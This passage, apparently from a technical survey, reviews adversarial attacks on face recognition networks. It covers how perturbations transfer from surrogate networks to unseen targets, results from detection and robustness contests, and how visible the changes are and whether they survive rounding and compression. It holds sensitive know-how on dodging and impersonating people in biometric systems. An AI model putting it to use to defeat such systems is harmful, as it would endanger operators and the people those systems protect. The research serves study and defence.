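Each figure comes from 200 pairs, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance, but PGD leads at every budget. At 1.02 grey levels, PGD does almost exactly as well as FGSM at 1.28, so it needs a budget about 20% smaller. On FaceNet in RobFR, BIM's median L∞ perturbation for dodging was 33% smaller than FGSM's.

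Mahmoudifar's PGD settings may explain the smaller gap. He divided the budget equally among seven steps, as Dong and colleagues did with theirs. Yang and colleagues used 20 steps that together could cover 1.5 times the budget, leaving the attack room to change direction.

The thesis's figures can also be used to check the threshold calculation. Before the attack, the average similarity was 0.607 for matching pairs and −0.009 for different people, and the threshold was 0.227. On average, dodging therefore has to lower the similarity by 0.380 and impersonation has to raise it by 0.236, a ratio of 1.6. As angles, these changes are 24.3 and 13.6 degrees, a ratio of 1.8.

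PGD reached 50% success at a budget of about 1.29 grey levels for dodging and about 0.70 (interpolated from the table) for impersonation. The ratio is also 1.8. The close agreement between averages may be partly luck, but it suggests that the position of the threshold explains most of impersonation's advantage in this experiment. By the same calculation, the two attacks would need equal budgets at a threshold of about 0.32.

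In RobFR, the same type of network had a threshold of 0.42, and impersonation needed a larger L∞ budget than dodging (1.31 grey levels compared with 1.17). The two networks were trained differently and the photographs came from different collections, but the reversal is what one would expect from the higher threshold.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare DeepFool, PGD and EAD on a modern embedding network, and none seems to have measured DeepFool adapted to FaceNet in the threshold form above. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool for classifiers, and RobFR includes neither DeepFool nor EAD.

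*Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) comes closest to this comparison. It tests a defence against FGSM, DeepFool and PGD on ArcFace, using 3,000 matching and 3,000 different-person pairs. But it leaves out EAD and scores verification by the equal error rate, which does not measure an attack's success at a fixed threshold.

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) ran PGD and FAB, the successor to DeepFool that stays close to the original image. The attacks altered the faces' appearance through an image generator instead of changing individual pixels. More iterations hardly reduced the size of FAB's perturbations, and the paper suggests reformulating FAB for face networks.

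RobFR contains indirect evidence about how much smaller EAD's perturbations might be in L1. If every pixel value had an equally steep slope, the smallest L∞ perturbation would equal the smallest L2 perturbation per value. If the slopes followed a bell curve, the L∞ figure would be about 1.25 times as large. For dodging with BIM, the ratio of the median L∞ size to the median L2 size per value is between 1.8 and 2.0 on all 15 networks, which suggests that a minority of pixel values have much steeper slopes than the rest. An attack that concentrates its changes on those values should achieve a much smaller L1 size than PGD or Carlini-Wagner, as EAD did on ImageNet. How much smaller depends on the steepest slopes, which can't be determined from these medians.

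## Attacks on networks the attacker cannot inspect

The attackers in RobFR's white-box tests and in the Turku thesis had the target network's gradients. Someone attacking a bank's or an airport's system usually lacks them and has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate network and hope that it also works on the target. DeepFool is poorly suited to this because it stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

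### Why a perturbation falls short on a second network

A small difference between the surrogate and the target can make an attack fail on the target, as the linear example from the DeepFool section shows. On a surrogate with slopes of (3, 4) and a score of 10, DeepFool's step was (−1.2, −1.6). If the target also has a score of 10 but has slopes of (4, 3), the same step lowers its score by 4.8 + 4.8 = 9.6. The target still gives the right answer, even after DeepFool adds its extra 2%. A step 4.2% longer than the original would fool both networks.

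For a linear target, a perturbation along the surrogate's gradient needs an L2 length of

length = margin / (‖w‖ × cos θ)

where w is the target's gradient, the margin is the target's, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. In the example, cos θ is 0.96. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identify the same two influences, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. They add a third, the variability of the surrogate's loss. If that loss is very irregular, the attack may settle on a point that works only for that one network.

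The gradients of real networks are far less aligned than those of these two. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an ImageNet experiment in which the gradients of different networks were at right angles. In the formula, an exact right angle would rule out transfer. But two random directions among 37,632 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.005, so gradients with a cosine of 0.1 look almost perpendicular and are still far more aligned than chance would predict. At a cosine of 0.1, with equal margins and gradient sizes, the perturbation would have to be ten times as long to fool the target as to fool the surrogate. This may be why transfer studies use budgets of 8 or 10 grey levels, while BIM's median white-box perturbation for dodging in RobFR was below 2.

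Attacks can transfer because networks trained for the same task have similar weaknesses. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimate that the perturbations that fool a network fill a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two networks share a significant part of it. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that, even when networks are similar, a particular altered image fools the target only if one of the target's boundaries runs between it and the original.

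### Margin, momentum and variety

The simplest way to improve transfer is to push the image further past the surrogate's decision boundary. Demontis and colleagues make the surrogate as confident as possible in its wrong answer, within a limit on the perturbation's size, instead of looking for the smallest perturbation. Raising the confidence parameter κ in the Carlini-Wagner and Elastic-Net attacks does much the same, and on handwritten digits it increased their transfer rates from about 1% to over 85%.

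A larger perturbation helps less if it mostly exploits features specific to the surrogate. The other remedies are meant to reduce the influence of those features on the gradient. Momentum averages the gradient over successive steps. Input-variation methods, such as the DI attack, randomly resize, pad or rotate the image before each gradient calculation, so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of it. An attacker can also average over several surrogates.

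Suppose every network has a slope of 3 for one shared pixel value and a slope of 4 for another value that no other network uses. The cosine between any two networks' gradients is then 9/25, or 0.36. If the attacker averages the gradients of four surrogates, the shared slope stays at 3 while each private slope shrinks to 1. The cosine with the gradient of a fifth network, the target, rises to 0.50, and it approaches 0.60 as more surrogates are added. The perturbation needed on the target falls from 2.8 times the white-box length with one surrogate to 2.0 times with four, and approaches 1.7 times with more.

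Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, prove a bound that covers all these methods. It limits the expected failure on unseen networks by the sum of three terms:

- the attack's failure on the surrogates
- a penalty for how sharply the surrogates' loss changes around the altered image
- a penalty for the difference between the surrogates and the targets

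They find that earlier methods usually reduce only one or two of these terms. An attacker can't measure the last term without knowing the target, so the bound is more useful for designing an attack than for predicting its success rate. The second term is also disputed, since *RobustBlack* (2024) notes conflicting results on whether a flatter loss improves transfer.

### PGD at two L2 budgets

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, measured both white-box and transfer success for untargeted PGD with 20 steps. They used two L2 budgets and two sets of photographs, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and FairFace, which is balanced across racial groups.

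| L2 budget | Photographs | White-box success | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | LFW | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | FairFace | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | LFW | 99.8% | 87.6% |
| 0.75 | FairFace | 99.8% | 5.3% |

Tripling the perturbation budget made most perturbations transfer to the target on LFW but hardly helped on FairFace, even though perturbations within the smaller budget already fooled the surrogate on nine out of ten photographs there. A photograph can evidently be very close to the surrogate's decision boundary and still far from the target's.

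Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. More than 75% of the faces in LFW and in a common training set are Caucasian, while more than 75% of those in FairFace are not. They argue that two networks produce less similar embeddings for kinds of faces that were rare in their training data. This is plausible, but LFW and FairFace may differ in other ways, such as pose and image quality. Comparing racial groups within one dataset would be a better test.

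The 87.6% is surprisingly high for such a small change. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 size of 0.75 on a 112 by 112 crop is a typical change of one grey level. Parlayıcı and colleagues' transferred attack dodged recognition only 3.2% of the time at eight grey levels. Kim and colleagues don't state the pixel scale for their budgets, so the contrast between the two sets is more reliable than the sizes.

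### The same network with a different crop

Perturbations can fail even when the attacker has the target network. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used one ArcFace network for both the attack and the recognition system, and changed only the software that finds and crops the face. They altered 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 celebrities, using seven face detectors and three attacks.

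These are some results for the momentum attack at a budget of 8 grey levels. The third column gives the average similarity between each altered photograph and its original, which the attacker wants to lower.

| Attacker's detector | System's detector | Similarity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | MTCNN | −0.16 | 100% |
| MTCNN | Dlib | 0.52 | 97% |
| MTCNN | OpenCV | 0.36 | 69% |
| Centerface | MTCNN | 0.60 | 67% |
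| Centerface | OpenCV | 0.63 | 31% |

The worst case was LowKey, an attack designed to protect photographs on social media, whose success rate fell from 100% to 22%. Different crops shift and rescale the face, so the pattern no longer lines up with the parts of the network the attacker computed it for. The overlap between crops is only a rough guide to the drop in success, explaining about 15% of the variation for attacks made with Centerface.

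The success rates also depend on the thresholds, which Croft and colleagues set separately for each detector at 5% false accepts. When the attacker's detector was MTCNN, the altered photographs stayed more similar to the originals under Dlib than under OpenCV, yet the attack succeeded more often under Dlib, so the Dlib system must have had a higher threshold. The similarity scores are therefore the better measure of how much of the perturbation's effect survived.

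Most of these tests reused the crop position from the unaltered photograph. A real system has to find the face again, and the perturbation disturbs the detector. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the altered images, the new crops overlapped the old ones by about 93%. That small shift raised the similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 for LowKey and from −0.16 to 0.00 for the momentum attack. The method of shrinking the image made little difference, except that the momentum attack almost completely failed when the attacker used the crudest method, which keeps the nearest pixel and discards the rest.

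Varying the inputs also helps against networks the attacker cannot inspect. Croft and colleagues averaged the loss over crops from five randomly chosen detectors and four kinds of resizing. Against the OpenCV system, this raised LowKey's success from 66% to 90% and the momentum attack's from 69% to 89%. But the attacker's detectors came from the same software library as the systems' detectors, so the test doesn't show how well the method works against a detector the attacker has never seen.

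### From dropout to retrained surrogates

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) was the first broad study of transfer between face networks. Zhong and Deng ran impersonation attacks on 10,000 pairs, with an L∞ budget of 10 grey levels and a threshold that allows 0.1% false accepts. In one test, the surrogate and target networks were both ResNet-50s trained on different photographs. An iterated attack on the embeddings transferred 66.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for one on the class scores. The class-score attack aimed at whichever training identity the surrogate gave for the target photograph, because the people in a face recognition test are usually not among the training classes.

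Their own method, DFANet, uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs inside the network to zero. On a ResNet-50 it drops about a tenth of the outputs of each convolutional layer, with a new selection at every step. The attacker thus gets a slightly different surrogate each time without training another network. These are the success rates for a harder pair of networks:

| Attack on the embeddings | Transfer success |
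|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 7.3% |
| With momentum | 22.1% |
| With dropout | 39.6% |
| With momentum and varied inputs | 74.1% |
| With momentum, varied inputs and dropout | 84.5% |

The dropout versions ran for 1,500 steps and the plain attack for 13, but extra steps barely changed the plain attack's success. Zhong and Deng tracked the distance between embeddings during the attacks and found that varied inputs and dropout made the attack weaker on the surrogate and stronger on the targets, as expected if these methods keep the attack from overfitting to the surrogate.

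They then altered just over 4,000 LFW photographs and submitted them to commercial services without any trial queries. Amazon's accuracy on the standard pairs fell from 99.5% to 69.3%, and Microsoft's fell from 98.1% to 70.9%. Guessing would give 50%. The services have presumably changed since 2020.

DFANet looks much weaker in a later comparison in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024). The paper also tested impersonation at 10 grey levels and 0.1% false accepts, but with the small MobileFace network as the surrogate. Its attack, DPA, trains two copies of the surrogate on a large set of faces, one starting from the released weights and the other from random ones. It saves both copies at several points during training and attacks all the saved networks together. At each step, it also shifts their internal values in the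 direction that hinders the attack, so that the perturbation has to work against that shift.

| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Four defended networks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM on embeddings | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| DFANet | 7.0% | 86.4% | 11.9% | 7.7% |
| Varied inputs (DI) | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% | 19.4% |
| DPA, saved networks only | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
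| DPA, complete | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 59.0% |

The plain attack transfers to IRSE50 73% of the time and to IR152 5% of the time, so a transfer rate means little unless the paper names both the surrogate and the target. Demontis and colleagues found that less complex models usually make better surrogates because their loss varies less. For faces, however, similarity to the target seems to matter more than simplicity. In Zhong and Deng's tests, the plain attack transferred to a ResNet-50 target 52.1% of the time from a similar network and 12.9% of the time from the much smaller MobileNet.

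Zhou and colleagues' comparison gives DPA an advantage, because the other attacks in the table used one fixed network and no extra training. The number of saved networks also contributes to DPA's success. With only the released network and the two final copies, its success rate against FaceNet was 33.6%, compared with 67.9% for the full collection.

Attackers now apply the same principle without a set limit on pixel changes. *DiffAttack* (2026) alters faces with an image generator, guided by an ensemble of three surrogate models.

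### Detecting attacks in the IJCB 2025 challenge

Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, describe a contest at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) in which teams defended against transferred attacks. The organisers computed the perturbations on an ArcFace network that took no further part. Teams could train on images from ten attacks:

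- iterated FGSM and four variants of it, with momentum (MI-FGSM), varied inputs (DI²-FGSM), shifted images (TI-FGSM) and noise in patches (PI-FGSM)
- DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the older optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues
- JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, and an evolutionary attack that needs no gradients

The Elastic-Net attack was not on the list. The final test used only four methods: PI-FGSM, SI-FGSM, a grid of black lines, and flips of the most significant bits. SI-FGSM combines gradients from several scaled copies of the image. The grid and the bit flips are crude distortions that Goswami and colleagues had used on VGG-Face. Tremoço and colleagues at one point describe all the test attacks as unseen, but PI-FGSM was also in the training set. SI-FGSM was new, although it is closely related to five of the training attacks.

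The winning detector, from the University of Bologna's BioLab team, was a small network trained to recognise each of the ten attacks separately. It added up its scores for the ten attacks to decide whether an image was altered. Its AUC was 0.9995, meaning an altered image got a higher score than an unaltered one in 99.95% of random pairings. At the chosen threshold, it missed 0.19% of the altered images and raised false alarms on 3.5% of the unaltered ones.

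The AUC mostly reflects the FGSM variants. The organisers made 11,000 dodging images with each of the four methods, and 220,000 impersonation images with only the two FGSM variants. If the detection test used all of them, 92% of the altered images came from FGSM variants and only 4% had grids. Results from another entrant, Team-Roma, support this estimate. Its detector had an AUC of 0.773 on grids but 0.989 overall, which is possible only if grids were at most about 5% of the altered images.

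Team-Roma's detector missed 8.7% of the altered images. Tremoço and colleagues attribute these misses to grids, but grids made up a smaller share of the altered images than that, so the detector must have missed other attacks too.

The 2019 hidden-layer detector often did little better than guessing on attacks it had not been trained on. BioLab's result is far better, but its test was easier because most of the altered images came from a family of attacks well represented in training. Neither test used perturbations designed to evade the detector.

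### Computed perturbations against visible damage

A second contest scored face recognition networks by how well they withstood the same four methods. Team-Roma won with a FaceNet-type network that blurs each image before processing it. The Gradient Ascent team came second with a network that tries to restore each image first. The table gives each attack's success rate, followed in brackets by the equal error rate under attack, which is the error rate when false accepts and false rejects are equally common.

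| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent |
|---|---|---|
| None | – (4.1%) | – (12.9%) |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% (6.5%) | 20.8% (15.0%) |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% (11.7%) | 27.6% (16.7%) |
| Dodging, grid lines | 71.1% (24.2%) | 73.2% (30.1%) |
| Dodging, flipped bits | 81.8% (22.9%) | 99.95% (50.7%) |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% (4.5%) | 10.9% (12.5%) |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% (7.1%) | 13.9% (13.0%) |

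Grid lines and flipped bits did far more damage than the computed perturbations, but they were also far larger, as in the VGG-Face experiments. Tremoço and colleagues report no perturbation sizes, so the table doesn't show which method does more damage for a given amount of change. When the attacker has the network's gradients, the calculation in the FGSM section shows that computed perturbations do more damage than random changes of the same size, which mostly cancel out.

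Crude damage, such as a thick black line or heavy noise, needs no surrogate, so it loses no effectiveness in transfer to another network. It also withstands blurring better, because averaging neighbouring pixels weakens a faint, fine pattern but leaves thick lines and heavy noise partly in place. This may also explain why PI-FGSM, whose noise comes in patches, succeeded against Team-Roma almost three times as often as SI-FGSM. It is unclear how much the blur protected Team-Roma's network, because the network was also much more accurate to begin with and the contest did not test it without the blur.

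Grid lines made Team-Roma's system reject 71.1% of matching pairs. With a new threshold chosen for the altered images, its false acceptance and false rejection rates would both have been 24.2%, which is the equal error rate. Matching pairs therefore still tended to score higher than pairs of different people, although their scores had fallen. Flipped bits left Gradient Ascent's network with an equal error rate of 50.7%, no better than guessing.

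Visible damage to an image does little to help impersonation, which requires moving the embedding towards one particular person. The organisers used only the FGSM variants for impersonation. Against the three best entries, both variants succeeded less often at impersonation than at dodging. The organisers conclude that disrupting a match is generally easier than impersonation. RobFR's white-box tests showed the opposite on 14 of 15 networks, and thresholds may account for some of the difference. Transfer probably matters too, because impersonation requires the direction towards one person to be similar in the surrogate and the target, while almost any large movement is enough for dodging. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* likewise reports that untargeted attacks transfer better than targeted ones.

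The final test included neither DeepFool nor Carlini-Wagner, so the challenge gives no separate result for either. The defenders used images from these attacks only for training. To make DeepFool's perturbations transfer, an attacker would at least have to lengthen them well beyond the usual 2%, and they would then no longer be minimum-norm.

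## What people can see, and what survives saving the image

A larger perturbation transfers better, but people are more likely to notice it. How noticeable it is depends on both its total size and where the attack changes the image.

### How the perturbations look

FGSM changes a pixel's red, green and blue values by equal amounts but sometimes in different directions, so a large enough perturbation budget covers the whole picture in an even, coloured grain. BIM and PGD produce a similar but less uniform grain.

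DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner change each value roughly in proportion to its slope, leaving a faint pattern that is strongest where the network is most sensitive. On a face, this is probably around the eyes and nose, where recognition networks focus most, according to *AEGIS*.

EAD makes a few large changes and treats the three colours separately, so its perturbation looks like a scatter of tinted specks.

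In the ImageNet comparison described earlier, the largest change to any colour value averaged 0.01 for the iterated L∞ attack and 0.293 for EAD, or about 2.5 and 75 levels on the 0–255 scale. Few people would notice a change of 2.5 levels, even across a whole photograph. A change of 75 levels is obvious if the pixel is large enough to see, as in an enlarged face crop, but easy to miss in a detailed photograph at normal size. Chen and colleagues describe EAD's images as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they measured norms, not what viewers noticed.

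L1 attacks may not need such strong specks. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far three newer L1 attacks could change any single value. On an ImageNet network, a limit of 4 levels lowered the success rate of one attack, L1-APGD, only from 89% to 85%. At the same L1 size, the limit reduced the median largest change to a value from 117 levels to 4 and spread the perturbation over about eight times as many values.

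The attack has to stay within the limit while it searches. In Shirian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, L1-APGD succeeded 92% of the time when the limit applied throughout the search, but only 47% when they clipped the finished perturbations instead. They did not test EAD or faces.

### Why changes show more on smooth skin

Hair already varies a lot from pixel to pixel, which hides added noise. A cheek or forehead varies little, so the same noise stands out. The structural similarity index, SSIM, takes this into account. It compares small patches x and y from the two images:

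SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. A score of 1 means the patches are identical. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches.

Suppose the pixel values in a patch of skin typically differ from their average by 3 levels, and those in a patch of hair by 30. Noise that is unrelated to the patch and leaves its average brightness unchanged gives these scores, with the usual c₂ of 58.5:

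| Noise | SSIM, skin | SSIM, hair |
|---|---|---|
| ±2.5 levels | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| ±8 levels | 0.54 | 0.97 |

People's judgements are roughly consistent with this. In a test described below, viewers spotted altered faces most easily when the faces had a lot of brightly lit skin.

An attacker can use a smaller budget where the face is smooth. One version of *AEGIS*, which alters the colours of 3D face avatars with PGD, multiplies the budget by 1.3 at the eyes but by only 0.6 on the forehead. This raised the average SSIM from 0.884 to 0.935, partly because the perturbation was smaller overall. The share of avatars that recognition networks still matched to the right person rose only from 0% to 1.25%.

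### LPIPS, PSNR and their disagreements

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal values differ between them. A score of 0 means no difference. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, describes LPIPS as closer to human vision than traditional measures.

Papers also report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is L2 on a logarithmic scale. If r is the typical change per value in grey levels, PSNR is 20 × log₁₀(255/r) decibels. Changing every value by 8 levels gives 30 dB. Yang and colleagues' median Carlini-Wagner perturbation for dodging on ArcFace was 0.79 levels, which gives about 50 dB.

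*AdvFaceGAN*, a 2025 paper on face impersonation, gives as rules of thumb that images look alike if SSIM is above 0.92 and that people can hardly see a difference if PSNR is above 30 dB. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) tested perturbations that stop networks from learning from a person's photographs, and its results show that the two rules can disagree. One older method, with a limit of 8 levels, met the PSNR rule at 32.9 dB but narrowly missed the SSIM rule at 0.912. The paper's own method had a slightly better SSIM (0.917) but a worse LPIPS (0.161 against 0.104), so which of the two methods rates as less visible depends on the measure.

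### Do norms predict what people see?

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether a small norm guarantees that two images look alike. They asked 399 people recruited online to name the digit or object in small pictures. One group saw original images, another saw attacked images meant to look unchanged, and a third saw images that stayed within similar limits but were designed to mislead people as well as the network. L0 here is the share of pixels changed.

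| Size of the change | Originals named correctly | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 of 4–5%, digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6, objects | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1, objects | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A small norm therefore doesn't guarantee that an image still looks like the original. It isn't necessary either, since slightly rotating or shifting a picture barely alters how it looks but changes it by an L2 norm of 15 or more.

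The misleading images were deliberate worst cases. A member of the team edited the digits by hand. For the objects, the attack started from or moved towards images with a low SSIM. Sharif and colleagues say their results do not mean that published attacks are visible.

The limits were also generous, since an L2 of 6 on a 32 by 32 pixel picture is a typical change of 28 levels, more than three times the usual face budget of 8. The study did not include faces or L1. It asked people what a picture showed, not whether somebody had altered it, and a viewer can recognise a dog while plainly seeing the noise on it.

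SSIM has similar weaknesses. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, and the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original picture. Adding random noise to the original gave a lower score, 0.87, although it still showed the same person. A high SSIM is therefore poor evidence that a face still looks like the same person.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked 18 people to compare 12 ImageNet photographs with altered versions and rate how visible the changes were. The alterations were made with FGSM, BIM, PGD, the momentum method, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, each at five strengths. DeepFool's changes were often undetectable, even though its weakest setting overshot the decision boundary by 25% instead of the usual 2%.

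Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for measuring visibility. Their results support this for L∞, whose rank correlation with the ratings was only 0.65, but not for L2, which reached 0.96, slightly above SSIM's 0.94. L∞ probably correlated less well because it counts only the largest change, and two attacks with the same peak can alter very different numbers of pixels. The images ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A high correlation across that range is weaker evidence that a measure can detect small differences between two nearly invisible attacks.

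Other studies disagree about which measures match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that the norms, SSIM and distances between a network's embeddings all failed to match it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reported a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and how often people noticed an attack. Both findings could be true if LPIPS predicts the average visibility of each attack but is often inaccurate for single images.

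There is less evidence on L1, the norm that EAD favours. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the altered images that looked closest to an original, and their ranking differed from L1's. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, limited SSIM instead of a norm. On digits and CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded about as often as EAD or more often, and its images had better perceptual quality.

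### Human judgements of altered faces

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested four dodging attacks that need no gradients from the network. One of them, NES, estimates the gradient from repeated queries, so it is the closest to PGD. Each viewer first saw an example of an obvious attack, then judged ten single faces as altered or unaltered, without the originals for comparison. Eleven people judged each face, and the majority decided. These are some of the results, where ε is the attack's budget setting and DSSIM rises as SSIM falls:

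| Attack | ε | Success | L2 | DSSIM | Faces judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 20 | 99.8% | 6.7 | 0.033 | 54% |
| Square | 12 | 85.8% | 8.5 | 0.033 | 71% |
| NES | 50 | 100% | 9.1 | 0.062 | 82% |
| Square | 14 | 93.0% | 10.0 | 0.047 | 60% |
| Square | 20 | 99.8% | 15.0 | 0.059 | 97% |

Bandits and Square had the same DSSIM in the first two rows, but viewers judged Square's images correctly more often. NES at ε = 50 had a smaller L2 size than Square at ε = 14 but was easier to spot. Each percentage comes from 100 faces and could be off by up to ten points, so only the larger differences are reliable.

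Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack both succeeded every time and escaped notice. Bandits came very close. It succeeded on 99.8% of pairs, and viewers were right 54% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

No face study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the visibility of all three families. *AEGIS* comes closest, because it tested DDN, a minimum-norm attack, as well as FGSM and PGD. Its main results give an average SSIM of 0.959, 0.884 and 0.812 for PGD at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but these budgets limit the avatar's colour coefficients, not its pixels. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) compares its own method's success and image quality with those of other attacks, including the gradient attacks FGSM, PGD and the momentum method. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), people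 judged altered faces, but the attacks were meant to disrupt face-swapping software.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

Saving an attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each colour value to a whole number. If an attack raises a value from 130 to 130.4, the saved file contains 130 and the change is lost. Rounding can also enlarge a change, as when 130.6 is saved as 131.

How much of a perturbation's effect survives depends on its size. Suppose the changes follow a bell curve, each is proportional to its slope, and the score is linear:

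| Typical change, in levels | Where it occurred | Values that return to the original | Effect that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | SuperDeepFool, ImageNet | nearly all | almost none |
| 0.20 | DeepFool, ImageNet | 99% | 18% |
| 0.39 | Carlini-Wagner, impersonation, easiest face network | 80% | 90% |
| 0.54 | Carlini-Wagner, dodging, easiest face network | 65% | 99% |
| 0.79 | Carlini-Wagner, dodging, ArcFace | 47% | nearly all |

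The face figures are medians from Yang and colleagues' RobFR benchmark. By this estimate, rounding would ruin most minimum-norm perturbations on ImageNet but have little effect on those on face networks. Real perturbations do not follow a bell curve exactly, so the percentages are approximate.

Losing even a small part of the perturbation when the image is saved can undo a minimum-norm attack. The extra 2% that DeepFool adds to its perturbation would cover a loss of 1% but not 10%. Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 has no margin, so Carlini and Wagner repair the image after rounding it.

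Rounding weakens EAD only a little, because its main changes are many levels in size. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, so rounding either removes the whole perturbation or moves every pixel by the same whole number of levels. Mahmoudifar's five FGSM budgets run from 0.26 to 1.28 levels. If he had saved his images as 8-bit files, the smallest perturbation would have vanished and the other four would all have become exactly one level. His dodging rates at those four budgets, which rise from 14.5% to 39.5%, would then have been identical to each other.

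Coarser rounding, one of the defences in RobFR, hindered BIM but gave no clear protection against Carlini-Wagner.

### Compression and other processing

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mix of broad and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely, so it tends to weaken the grain left by sign steps and the isolated specks left by EAD. In RobFR, JPEG compression had the same mixed effect as coarser rounding. *Unlearnable Faces* points out that shrinking an image also averages away fine grain.

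*AEGIS* measured how well its perturbations survived 49 kinds of processing, including JPEG compression, blurring, noise removal and restoration by neural networks. With the uniform budget of 0.2, the recognition networks matched an average of 0.44% of the processed avatars to the right person. With the less visible version, which spares smooth skin, they matched an average of 4.83%, and 15% after the harshest series of cleaning steps. Making the perturbation harder to see therefore makes it easier to remove. Pixel noise may survive less well than these perturbations, which are part of the avatar's surface.

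Printed or worn patterns are harder to keep effective because they must also survive being captured by a camera. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) report in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide identity in images, that early patterns designed without accounting for the camera's processing lost much of their effect.

### Does invisibility matter?

Most research treats invisibility as one reason these attacks are dangerous. Sharif and colleagues argue that if a person notices an attack, such as a disguise at an airport, staff can often stop it by ordinary means. People who alter their own photographs to avoid recognition also want the pictures to look good, so Wei and colleagues list "no visible flaws" among the requirements for hiding identity.

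Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, object that nobody watches many deployed systems, such as automatic door locks. Their attack uses a printed portrait under coloured light, which any bystander would notice. It got past a complete recognition system, including a check for fake faces, 88% of the time. They also surveyed people in the industry, who rated easy, visible attacks as more dangerous than sophisticated, invisible ones. The survey measures professional opinion, not how often such attacks happen, but it is a good reason not to assume that visible attacks are harmless.

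*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) points out that friends do not compare a shared photograph with the original, so they miss weak changes. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues showed people one face at a time, which is closer to this situation than Fezza and colleagues' side-by-side ratings.

If nobody looks at the image, an attacker has no reason to stay within 8 levels, except to get past software that checks for altered or poor-quality pictures. The size of the smallest successful perturbation still measures how sensitive the network is, but an attacker at an unattended door can use a much larger one.
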